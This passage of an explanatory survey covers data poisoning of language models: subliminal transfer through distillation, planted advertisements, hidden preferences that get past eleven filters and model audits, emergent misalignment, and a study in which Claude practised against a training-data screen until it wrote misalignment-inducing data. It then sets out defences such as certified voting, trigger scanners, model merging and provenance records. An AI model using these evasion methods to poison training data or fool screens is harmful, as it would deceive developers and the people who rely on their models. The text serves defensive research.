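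Filtering text is even less useful when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In on-policy distillation, an increasingly common method, the student writes the text and the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next word. Tang and colleagues removed any text that mentioned the target animal, and the teacher's preference for that animal still passed to the student. A few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. Much of the signal came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, even where the text contained none. Leaving those names out of the calculation reduced the transfer sharply but did not end it.

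### Ordinary poison passed on by a teacher

Choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's greatly weakens subliminal transfer through numbers, but it does not protect against a teacher whose answers openly contain the poison. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who is one of many contractors writing example answers for the teacher. The attacker can add examples once and does not control how either model is trained.

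In the main experiment, the poison made Gemma2-9B insert advertisements for an invented shop into its answers. The researchers fine-tuned this teacher on 10,000 examples, then trained the smaller Gemma2-2B on the teacher's answers to 5,000 requests. The targeted attack was meant to produce advertisements only in summaries of product reviews, and the broad attack in as many kinds of answer as possible. The table shows how often each model included an advertisement, which clean models never did.

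| Attack and poison count | Tasks tested | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, 25 examples | Review summaries | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Targeted, 25 examples | Other tasks | 0% | 0% |
| Broad, 50 examples | Tasks used in distillation | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Broad, 50 examples | Tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |

The gap between the teacher's 69.4% and the student's 76.9% could be due to chance, since results varied by several points across the three runs. But the student also had the higher rate in the other pairs of models tested, including pairs from different families. For example, the targeted rate was 55.6% for a Gemma2-9B teacher and 74.6% for its Qwen2-7B student. The same happened with other kinds of poison. One teacher imported an unsafe software library in 58% of its programs, and its student did so in 77%.

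The amount of poison each model sees probably explains why the broad attack spread so much further in the student. Only 50 of the teacher's 10,000 examples were poisoned, or 0.5%. If the teacher then put an advertisement in 69.2% of its 5,000 answers, the student trained on

0.692 × 5,000 = 3,460

poisoned examples. The teacher had turned the attacker's 50 examples into nearly 70 times as many, spread over ten tasks, and the student learned to advertise almost everywhere.

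The experiment gave the attacker a considerable advantage. The attacker knew what kinds of request the student's developer would use, and the teacher's clean examples came from other tasks, so the 25 poisoned summaries were the only summaries in that round of training. A real teacher would probably have been trained on many clean summaries of reviews, and the attack might then need more poisoned ones.

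Filters did not catch the poisoned examples before they reached the teacher. Their average perplexity was 7.8, compared with 14.1 for clean examples, so a filter that removes text that a model predicts poorly would have kept them. A language model used to score the poisoned examples for bias gave them the same low scores as ordinary answers. Chaudhari and colleagues recommend specific rules for each task, such as one that bars review summaries from suggesting other products.

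The student's developer may have a better chance of noticing. Finding 25 bad examples among 10,000 is hard, but about seven in ten of the teacher's review summaries contained an advertisement for the same shop. Anyone who read a dozen of them would probably become suspicious. A slanted account of an event or a slightly unsafe line of code would be harder to spot, even if it appeared just as often.

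### How one teacher reaches many students

Companies including Google and OpenAI have offered services that let customers train their own "student" models on the answers of a large "teacher" model. An attacker who poisons the teacher once could affect these students without knowing who the customers are. Each customer sends different requests and receives newly written answers, so comparing the data with a list of known poisoned examples would find nothing. Deleting the original poisoned examples and retraining the teacher would not repair existing students. Their developers would have to find out that the teacher was poisoned, then retrain or repair each student separately.

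A student model can later serve as the teacher for another model. Chaudhari and colleagues tested only one round of distillation, so it is unclear whether the poison would keep spreading, but a student that includes ads in 73.6% of its answers would give the next model many examples to learn from.

Subliminal traits pass most easily between models with the same base. Models often share a base because companies build several products from one model and people fine-tune the same open model. A developer who trains one version on another's reasoning might unintentionally pass on a tendency to cheat on tests, even after discarding every solution that cheated. The developer may not know that the original version had this tendency. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* therefore proposes that safety checks cover where a model and its training data came from,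 as well as how the model behaves.

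## A poisoned dataset that filtering and paraphrasing did not clean

Ordinary text can carry a hidden preference from one model family to another, which lists of numbers rarely do. In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026, revised October 2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues passed preferences from Google's Gemma to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 through very short answers to everyday requests. They tested 11 ways of cleaning the data before training, including a filter that used exact knowledge of how the attack worked, but none reliably removed the preference.

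### How data-level defences look for poison

The simplest data-level defence counts words. It compares how often each word w appears in the suspect dataset with how often it appears in a reference dataset that the developer trusts:

ratio(w) = f(w, suspect) / (f(w, reference) + 1/N).

Here f is the word's share of the words in a dataset, and N is the size of the reference dataset. The 1/N term prevents division by zero when a word is missing from the reference. If a trigger makes up one in 1,000 words of the suspect data and one in 100,000 of a very large reference, its ratio is about 100. The defence deletes every example containing a word whose ratio is above a threshold. Draganov and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that would delete no more than 5% of a separate clean dataset.

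The study also used a language model, GPT-5.1-mini, as a judge. The model read up to 1,000 examples, described anything suspicious, and then checked every example against that description. Unlike a word count, a judge can recognise a harmful idea expressed in ordinary words, but it needs some indication of what to look for.

In paraphrasing, another model rewrites every answer, so the poisoned ones don't have to be found first. Rewriting should keep the content but destroy any signal in the exact wording. On poisoned web comments, paraphrasing removed most triggers but left most planted opinions in place.

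Other methods turn each example into a list of numbers, called a representation, so that similar examples lie close together, and then look for outliers. Activation clustering sorts the examples into groups and treats a small group that stands apart as suspect. Spectral signatures finds the direction v in which the representations vary most and gives each example the score

s_i = ((r_i − r̄) · v)²,

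where r_i is the example's representation and r̄ is the average. It deletes the examples with the highest scores. Poisoned examples that resemble one another lie on the same side of the average, so together they can create such a direction. SPECTRE refines this method by first estimating the normal spread of the data in a way that a few outliers can't distort. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags examples that end up alone after only a few splits.

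### Attacks that the filters stop

Draganov and colleagues first tried the filters on older attacks. One used a backdoor dataset in which every poisoned example contained a rare trigger word. Both the word check and the judge found all the poisoned examples. The judge also deleted 6% of the unpoisoned examples, but those showed bad behaviour too.

Two datasets by Betley and colleagues were harder to filter because each example looked harmless. One consisted of facts about Hitler and made models adopt his persona. The word check and the judge both found all of its poisoned examples when they had detailed information about the attack. In the other dataset, which was about Israeli dishes, the judge again found all the poisoned examples, but the word check found none.

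The researchers also rebuilt two attacks by Davies and colleagues that hide answers in a code. In one, the model appears to name a random flower, but the flower it names encodes its answer to a multiple-choice question. A judge that knew the code removed all 1,035 coded examples of each attack and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. The test was fairly easy because the coded requests looked very different from the ordinary ones.

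### Short answers from a biased teacher

*Phantom Transfer* starts from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 sample requests used to train assistants. The teacher model, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, had instructions to love a target, let that love influence its answers, and use as few words as possible. The four main targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom.

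The researchers then deleted every answer that seemed to reveal the preference. They searched for about 100 words and phrases per target, including words only loosely associated with Britain, such as "lovely" and "brilliant". A judge also scored each remaining example three times for positive feeling towards the target, and they discarded any example that scored above zero even once. The remaining answers looked dull. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the Gemma model with the pro-UK preference replied, "A software intermediary."

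A developer who wanted a terse assistant might use such data, and it did make the students terse. GPT-4.1's average answer shrank from 273 characters to 33. To measure the hidden effect, the researchers asked each student 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite religion" and counted how often it named the target. The table shows the results with Gemma as the teacher.

| Target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma-3-12B | OLMo-2-13B |
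|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 80% | 66% | 62% | 42% |
| Reagan | 84% | 76% | 92% | 74% |
| Stalin | 16% | 65% | 18% | 2% |
| United Kingdom | 44% | 46% | 34% | 10% |

Students trained on an unbiased teacher's answers named the target at most 2% of the time. The poisoned students rarely named it as their *least* favourite, so most had learned a preference for it and not just a tendency to mention it.

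The attack's average success rate across all targets and students was 37% with GPT-4.1 as the teacher and 51% with Gemma. GPT-4.1's data worked best when GPT-4.1 was also the student, with a success rate of at least 90% for every target except Stalin. Sharing a base model may therefore still help, although Gemma's data affected GPT-4.1 Mini more than Gemma itself. GPT-4.1's Stalin data had almost no effect on any student, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4.1 would not adopt a Stalin-loving persona.

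They later trained three more students on 20,000 of Gemma's examples. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%, while the newer Gemma-4-12B named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%. Llama-3.1-8B named Reagan 74% of the time and Catholicism 40%. An attacker could therefore expect some effect on most models but could not easily predict its size.

The choice of target mattered even more in a test with 30 public figures. In the largest student, Gemma-3-27B, 11 figures gained at least ten percentage points and seven gained nothing. Neil Armstrong gained the most, at 54 points. In each of the two smaller Gemma models, only six figures gained ten points or more. Figures the model already favored tended to gain more, but this pattern was weak in the largest model.

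The method can also change what a model claims about itself. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B and 5,000 poisoned examples, 56% of answers included a claim to be conscious, compared with 16% after clean training. Claims to be smarter than people or other models appeared in 100% of answers, compared with 10% after clean training.

### Eleven defences

Draganov and colleagues tested two versions each of the word check and the judge: a basic version with no information about the attack, and an informed one. The informed word check compared the suspect data with a clean version of the same dataset, so the poison was the only difference between them. The informed judge had a full description of the target and the method, and a list of direct and indirect signs to look for. The researchers also trained a classifier on labelled examples of clean data and of poison for all four targets. One of the 11 defences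 was a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on Gemma's data.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% | 63% |
| Random deletion | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% | 60% |
| Word check, basic | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% | 63% |
| Word check, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% | 61% |
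| Judge, basic | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% | 54% |
| Judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% | 33% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% | 50% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% | 63% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% | 58% |
| Isolation Forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% | 57% |
| Trained classifier | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% | 32% |

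Small differences in the table mean little, because each figure comes from one training run and about 50 questions. For example, random deletion lowered the UK rate by 10 points, and Isolation Forest appeared to raise the Stalin rate by 11.

The word checks deleted 4–5% of the poisoned examples, and even the informed judge deleted no more than 5.8%. On clean data, the basic word check deleted 3.6% and the basic judge 7.8%, so the filters did little better than chance. The word checks often flagged blocks of computer code. The informed judge caught faint traces of Britishness, such as "bin liners" in a list of party supplies, but deleting those examples left most of the preference intact.

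Paraphrasing reduced the average more, from 63% to 33% in GPT-4.1 Mini and from 51% to 36% across all four main students. The researchers call these reductions marginal, which understates them, but a model that names the target in a third of its answers is still clearly poisoned. Paraphrasing had no visible effect on the UK preference in GPT-4.1 Mini.

The trained classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely but failed against the other three. It identified the source of only 30–40% of examples, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five kinds, and it recognised the Stalin data best. Real defenders would not normally have thousands of labelled examples of the poison they were looking for.

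The four outlier methods were unlikely to work in this test because they look for a minority that differs from the rest, and every example in these datasets was poisoned. Activation clustering and spectral signatures were also designed to use representations from a model trained on the suspect data, but Draganov and colleagues used a general-purpose sentence model. These results therefore don't show how well the outlier methods would find the same poison in a mostly clean dataset.

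### Where the signal might be

The researchers can't identify the poison in any particular answer. They suggest that language models learn many of the same associations during pretraining, linking small choices of wording and emphasis to people, countries and beliefs. A biased teacher would make the choices linked to its preference slightly more often, and a student from another model family could pick up the preference from this pattern because it has similar associations.

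Requests that allow many good answers give the teacher more choices in which its bias can show, and a test of different kinds of request supports this idea. GPT-5.1-mini rated each Alpaca request by how many good answers it allowed, from sums with one answer to stories with many. Gemma-3 named Catholicism more than 50% of the time after training on 5,000 poisoned answers to very open requests, but less than 20% of the time when the requests were moderately open.

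In another test, the researchers made biased data with a steering vector instead of an instruction and left it unfiltered. Many examples openly praised the target, yet students usually named the target or something closely related less than 20% of the time, which the researchers found confusing. Blank and colleagues had found that steering vectors explained much of the transfer through number lists, so transfer through ordinary text may involve a different mechanism. However, the vector came from a smaller Gemma model and these datasets had only 10,000 examples, which may explain part of the difference.

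### Why the share of poison mattered

Draganov and colleagues found that their attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, both of which are 40% poison. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, even when the models were trained on very different amounts of clean text.

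The likely reason is that clean data oppose a general preference but hardly affect a backdoor. Suppose that p, a number from 0 to 1, measures how strongly a model favours the target. Poisoned examples pull p towards 1, and clean examples pull it towards 0 with k times the force. At a poison rate ρ, the two pulls balance when

ρ(1 − p) = k(1 − ρ)p,

which gives

p = ρ / (ρ + k(1 − ρ)).

The formula does not include the total number of examples, so both 40% mixtures lead to the same preference. For a backdoor, p would measure the behaviour when the trigger is present. Clean examples almost never contain the trigger, so k is close to zero and p moves towards 1 at almost any poison rate. Whether p gets close to 1 then depends on how many poisoned examples the model trains on.

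This is only a rough model, and Draganov and colleagues tested this with one target and one student. But it fits their finding that adding poisoned answers to very narrow requests, such as sums, to the strongest poison worked better than adding clean answers. The narrow answers had little poisoning effect of their own, but they probably counteracted the strongest poison less than clean answers did.

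A developer could therefore weaken this attack by adding clean data, if enough trustworthy data were available. But adding clean data might help an attacker who used a trigger, since Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples could supply the contrast a model needs to learn a backdoor.

### Auditing the finished models

If a developer can't find poison in the data, testing the trained model may still reveal it. Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds of audit on student models with a preference for Reagan. In the first, an automated tool called Petri had one language model question the student at length and another score the conversation. The second, prefilling, started the student's answer with words such as "My loyalty is to" and let the student continue. The third asked direct questions, such as what the student's favourite thing was. GPT-5 judged the answers from the last two audits.

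Petri hardly distinguished the poisoned students from an unpoisoned Gemma-3. Under the standard instructions, the students scored between 6.2 and 7.8 on its ten-point scale for whether a model needed attention, and the unpoisoned model scored 6.4. Telling Petri to look for favouritism did not help much.

Direct questions worked better. GPT-5 concluded that something was wrong with the poisoned students in every trial, compared with 30% of trials for the control. But it mentioned Reagan in only 40% of trials with GPT-4.1, 30% with Gemma, and none with the other two students. The control was always a Gemma model, so some of the differences between it and the poisoned students may have nothing to do with the poison.

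The audits did worse when the preference had a trigger. To make this version, the researchers told Gemma to love Reagan while it rewrote the requests and to love Catholicism while it answered them. They then filtered out mentions of both and mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones. Students trained on the mixture named Catholicism more often when a question about religion mentioned Reagan. Mentioning the United States had a smaller effect, and mentioning unrelated subjects had a smaller one still. The effect remained after filtering by the informed judge and after paraphrasing. The reverse version, in which Catholicism triggered a preference for Reagan, worked much less well.

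Direct questions raised suspicion in 0–20% of trials for three of these backdoored students, compared with 10% for the control. For Gemma, the figure was 80%, but the judge did not mention Reagan or Catholicism in any trial.

An ordinary test of ability might have given a clearer warning. On MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice exam, GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 29% after training on Gemma's poisoned data and 56% after training on its clean data. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, it averaged 61% after training on the poisoned data and 70% after training on the clean data. But a developer without a clean version of the dataset might blame the lower score on training the model to give very short answers.

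Audits have worked better on models that misbehave openly. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. The three sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the same audit would find a backdoor.

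### How realistic the attack is

The main experiments gave the attacker control of every training example. An outsider who plants comments on web pages has far less control, and even the 40% mixtures contained far more poisoned data than such a person could supply. The attack is more plausible if someone publishes a complete dataset for others to use, or if a developer trains a student on answers from a teacher that already has a hidden preference. Using several teachers may not prevent it. When Gemma and GPT-4.1 each supplied half of the answers and shared a bias, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target 22–44% of the time.

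The planted trait was also simple. Most of the test questions asked for a favourite in no more than five words, much like the terse training examples, so they don't show whether a student would favour Reagan in a long essay about tax policy. Petri's low scores for unusual praise or loyalty suggest that the preference didn't show much in longer conversations, although the Petri tests may have failed to detect it. Anyone who asked these students for their favourite president would have noticed the preference quickly, but a tester might not think to ask about presidents.

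Draganov and colleagues showed that a dataset can change a model even when a well-informed judge has approved every example in it. They therefore recommend keeping records of where data came from, looking for patterns across whole datasets, and examining a model's activations before and after training. They did not test reinforcement learning, longer answers or goals such as writing bad code, and they did not ask independent human reviewers to inspect the data.

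### A model that practised against the screen

Besides planting a preference, poisoned data might cause a worse problem called emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of data, such as insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. This can happen even when every training example looks harmless.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), an analysis of more than a million answers, reports that models learned the intended task before emergent misalignment appeared, so stopping training early could prevent it. The misalignment was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

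Trying to repair a misaligned model can hide the problem from standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Afterward, only 0.1% of the model's answers to eight standard test questions were misaligned. When the researchers added an instruction resembling those in the insecure-code data, a substantial share of its answers to two of the questions were misaligned again.

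In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model could produce such data deliberately. They asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to write examples that would cause misalignment in a small model used only for research. The examples also had to pass a screen similar to one Anthropic uses on its training data, and Claude could practise against that screen. After enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by placing the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

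Unlimited practice gives an attacker a large advantage. If a screen caught 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

An attacker who learns from each failure should do better than that. Balcells Obeso and colleagues describe their test as deliberately one-sided, since Anthropic's screen is only one of several defences and outsiders can't normally practise against it. But developers of open training sets often publish their filters, which an attacker can download and practise against in private. The researchers never deployed the misaligned models, and suggest using the successful examples to improve future screens.

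## Defences that do not depend on recognising the poison

An attacker who can practise against a filter will usually get past it eventually, and a model audit can miss a backdoor if nobody tries the trigger. A developer can instead arrange the training so that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change an answer, whatever they look like. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a way to do this for classifiers. The method is a certified defence, meaning it comes with a proof that up to a stated number of poisoned examples cannot change a given prediction.

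### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The developer divides the training set into k slices and trains a separate classifier on each. The classifiers then vote on each new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

An example's slice has to depend only on its own content. For pictures, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided the total by the number of slices, k, and used the remainder as the slice number. An extra picture goes into one slice and leaves the others unchanged. If they had cut a sorted list into equal parts, one extra picture could have pushed others across every boundary and changed all the classifiers. Training also has to be repeatable, so they sorted the pictures in each slice and fixed the random seeds.

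Suppose an attacker inserts r poisoned examples. They can affect at most r slices, so all the other classifiers are the same as before and vote the same way. At worst, each affected classifier switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two votes. If the winner had n₁ votes and the runner-up had n₂, the winner stays ahead as long as

r < (n₁ − n₂) / 2.

Take 1,000 classifiers, of which 700 vote for "stop sign", 180 for "speed limit" and the rest for other signs. The limit is

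(700 − 180) / 2 = 260.

After 260 switched votes, the two answers are tied at 440. A fixed rule breaks ties, so the guarantee covers 260 insertions if ties go to "stop sign" and 259 if they go to "speed limit". Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the original disappears from one slice and the new version may land in another. The same vote therefore protects against only about 130 altered examples.

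The proof makes no assumption about what the poison looks like, and it holds even if the attacker completely controls every affected classifier. The developer can calculate the guarantee without a clean training set. If classifiers trained on a possibly poisoned set vote 700 to 180, removing up to 259 poisoned examples from that set would not have changed the answer. The guarantee also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, provided the trigger would not fool classifiers trained on clean data.

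### What the guarantee costs

Each classifier is trained on only a small part of the data, so it is less accurate than one trained on all of it. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions that the method could provably withstand while classifying at least half of the test pictures correctly.

| Pictures | Slices | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
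|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Digits are so easy to learn that 3,000 classifiers trained on about 20 pictures each are still accurate when their votes are combined. For the other two tasks, adding slices made the guarantee smaller. More classifiers could in principle provide a bigger margin, but these were so weak that they rarely agreed.

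Levine and Feizi got much larger guarantees against an attacker who can change labels but not pictures. Each classifier could then learn from all the pictures, but it used only the labels in its own slice. With 1,000 slices of the small photographs, the vote was 89.0% accurate and could withstand 392 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later obtained larger guarantees from this method by using each example in several classifiers. However, *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if the most data-efficient learner needs n examples to do a task, a training set of N examples can withstand only N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If the conjecture is true, voting with that learner is already close to the best possible defence.

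That is bad news for pretraining, where a good language model needs an enormous amount of text. Cutting 11 trillion tokens into 1,000 slices would leave 11 billion for each model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with

11 billion / 20 = 550 million

parameters, slightly smaller than the smallest model in the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues. Training all 1,000 would take far less computing than training one model with 520 billion parameters on the full set, but none of them would come close to its ability. The operator would also have to run all of them for every token of an answer. Using fewer slices wouldn't help much, because a guarantee against 250 inserted documents requires at least 500 models even when they all agree.

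### Certifying generated text

The original proof also doesn't carry over directly to text, because a language model writes one token at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A guarantee for the tenth token holds only if poison hasn't changed any of the first nine.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, deal with this by having the models vote on each token in turn, so the guarantee for a passage is the smallest guarantee for any token in it. They also certify that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful answer, which is less strict than certifying that the answer won't change. In the vote of 700 to 180, 261 switched votes could be enough to change the winner, while a harmful answer that no model had chosen would need 351 to win.

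They tested this on an agent's choice of tools. They divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 slices of 100, then fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each slice. The models' vote chose the right tool in 67% of tests, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples (0.5% of the data) to make the agent call a different tool. However, running all 500 models on a single graphics processor increased the time per answer from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. An operator with enough processors could avoid this delay by running the models in parallel.

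These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning examples. The 500 copies all started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in its pretraining text could be in every copy, and all 500 might vote for the attacker's command.

The guarantees were much weaker for models trained on human preferences, where Ghitu and Wicker used only 20 slices. Against nine changes to the data, plain voting could guarantee the first token of 10–46% of answers, depending on the model. Voting also helped when they poisoned 10% of the preferences, an attack too large for any guarantee. The highest attack success rate for a single model was 48.9%, and voting cut that to 5.7%.

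### Recovering a trigger from a finished model

Someone who downloads a finished model can't change how it was trained, but they can search it for a backdoor. For an image classifier, one method is to look for a small change that pushes every picture into the same class. Searching for a trigger phrase is harder. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token triggers is

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²².

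Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of this search by getting the model to repeat its poisoned training examples. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models often reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. Their scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates continuations under 510 different settings for choosing the next token. It then collects the strings that recur in the output.

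The scanner scores these strings by three effects that triggers tend to have: the model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, becomes more certain of its next token, and gives an answer unlike its usual one. It then adds each of the ten highest-scoring strings to ordinary questions, and flags the model if one of them makes the answers to different questions nearly identical.

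It flagged 36 of 41 models that produced a fixed hostile sentence after a trigger, and none of 13 clean models. Thirteen is too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, though. If the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, the chance of seeing no false alarms among 13 would still be

0.8¹³ ≈ 5%.

A false-alarm rate anywhere near that would be a serious problem for anyone scanning thousands of public models.

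For models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, the researchers changed the final test to look for strings that at least doubled the share of insecure programs. They detected five of the six models. In one case, the recovered string didn't resemble the real trigger but still set off the backdoor. Inexact triggers often work, so a scanner may not need to find the exact phrase.

The method assumes that the defender has the model's parameters, that the trigger is a fixed phrase, and that the model memorised the poisoned examples. The final test also has to suit the backdoor, since a check for identical answers could miss a backdoor that changes the model's opinion but lets the wording vary. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence and acknowledges that it may miss some kinds of backdoor, such as those with triggers that a developer added to identify its own model.

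The assumption about memorisation may not always hold. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their own method takes a public model, which they assume is clean, and trains it to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never include the trigger, so it should learn the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on other prompts and look for those where the activations differ most.

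The method ranked 518 groups of test prompts, and the researchers scored it on how close to the top it placed the groups related to each backdoor. A perfect ranking scores 1. Across eight backdoored models, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest score was for a rare-string trigger. The method needs test prompts that come close to the trigger, and the researchers included a few such groups because they expected any large collection to contain some. That expectation is reasonable for a trigger such as enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but much less so for an arbitrary string.

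Triggers defined by meaning can be hard to recover even for someone who already knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with that knowledge and recovered the triggers of simple backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic tests.

### Weakening a backdoor without finding it

A developer who can't find the trigger can still try to weaken any backdoor that might be there. The usual method is to fine-tune the model on clean examples, which removes some backdoors but not others. Fine-pruning first removes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs, because some of them may serve only the backdoor, and then fine-tunes what remains.

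In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor whose trigger they knew, then trained the model to ignore that trigger. They found that backdoors with the same purpose change a model's activations in similar ways, even when their triggers are quite different. Removing the known backdoor therefore weakened the unknown one too. The defender needs to know the attacker's goal, such as making the model obey harmful requests, but not the attacker's trigger.

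In *Lethe* (USENIX Security 2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues merge the suspect model with a clean one. They consider a customer who pays an outside company to fine-tune a model and gets it back with a backdoor. The customer still has the original pretrained model and the training data, but lacks the resources to repeat the whole job. Instead, the customer fine-tunes a second copy of the pretrained model on 10% of the clean data, using LoRA, which needs less computing power than full fine-tuning. The customer then blends the parameters of this copy with those of the suspect model.

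A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Let θ₀ be the parameters of the pretrained model, s the change that teaches it the task, and b the change that adds the backdoor. If the clean copy has learned the task in the same way, blending the two models with a weight t on the clean copy gives

(1 − t)(θ₀ + s + b) + t(θ₀ + s) = θ₀ + s + (1 − t)b.

The task skill remains intact while the backdoor's contribution shrinks. In practice, the two copies learn somewhat different changes, and a model's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its parameters. Lethe also blends along an arc instead of a straight line, but the difference is small when the models are close together.

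Lethe then supplements the prompt with dictionary definitions of important words in the request, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. In one test on Llama-2, merging alone cut the attack success rate from 100% to 12.9%, and adding definitions lowered it to 3.1%.

Chen and colleagues tested Lethe against eight attacks on models with up to 13 billion parameters and compared it with eight other defences. The table shows attack success rates for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The first three attacks make the model mislabel the emotion in a message, and the last two affect its answers in conversation.

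| How the attack works | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs several trigger words together | 100% | 100% | 14.0% | 3.1% |
| Edits a few parameters directly | 100% | 8.7% | 38.1% | 5.2% |
| Poisons the model's early layers | 76.1% | 0.3% | 26.7% | 2.0% |
| Spreads the trigger over several messages | 38.0% | 18.5% | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Uses a topic as the trigger | 43.0% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 3.0% |

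Lethe was the most consistent of these defences, but not always the best. It took about half an hour to prepare, compared with nearly four hours for full fine-tuning on the emotion data. It usually did little harm to normal performance, though one DeepSeek model's score on clean conversations fell from 93% to 79%. The definitions sometimes failed because they explained trivial words or used the wrong meaning, as when the dictionary defined "get" as a kind of tennis shot.

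An attacker who knows about Lethe can partly resist it. Chen and colleagues subtracted a clean model from a backdoored one in advance to weaken the effect of merging, and the attack's success rate after treatment rose to 15.3%. Hiding triggers in the dictionary definitions gave a rate of 13.5%. The paper's text gives 8.6% for this second attack, with no explanation of the difference. When the defender had no trustworthy data and used 1,600 examples written by GPT-5 instead, the ordinary attack succeeded 6.7% of the time and accuracy was about seven points lower than with real data.

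Lethe's most important assumption is that the pretrained model is clean. In the calculation above, merging shrinks only b, the change that came with fine-tuning. A backdoor learned from poisoned web text would already be in θ₀, so both copies would contain it. Lethe therefore suits a customer who distrusts the company that did the fine-tuning, but it offers little protection from poison in the pretraining data.

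### Records of where the data came from

A provenance record lists where a piece of data came from and who has changed it since. To start one, the publisher calculates a checksum of the file and signs it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. Whoever later filters, translates or labels the data adds a signed entry:

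entry_t = (checksum of entry_(t−1), checksum of the input, checksum of the output, what was done, by whom).

If someone alters an old entry, its checksum no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Anyone who controlled all the keys could still rewrite the whole chain, so other organisations should keep copies.

These records can show that a dataset is the one its publisher released and who was responsible for each change. But they can't show that the content is true or that its author meant well, since a dishonest contractor can sign poisoned answers with a genuine key.

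Provenance records are weakest for anonymous web text. A crawler can record that an address returned a certain text at a certain time, but it usually can't establish who wrote it. If the owner of a blog signed each page, the signature would also cover comments left by strangers. A signed copy of Wikipedia would be authentic even if it was made just after somebody vandalised an article. A developer could train only on signed text from known authors, but that would exclude most of the web.

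Records of where web text came from are still useful after an attack. If a developer learns that a website has been feeding false code to crawlers since March, good records would show which documents came from that site, which training sets included them and which models trained on those sets. The developer could then test or retrain only those models.

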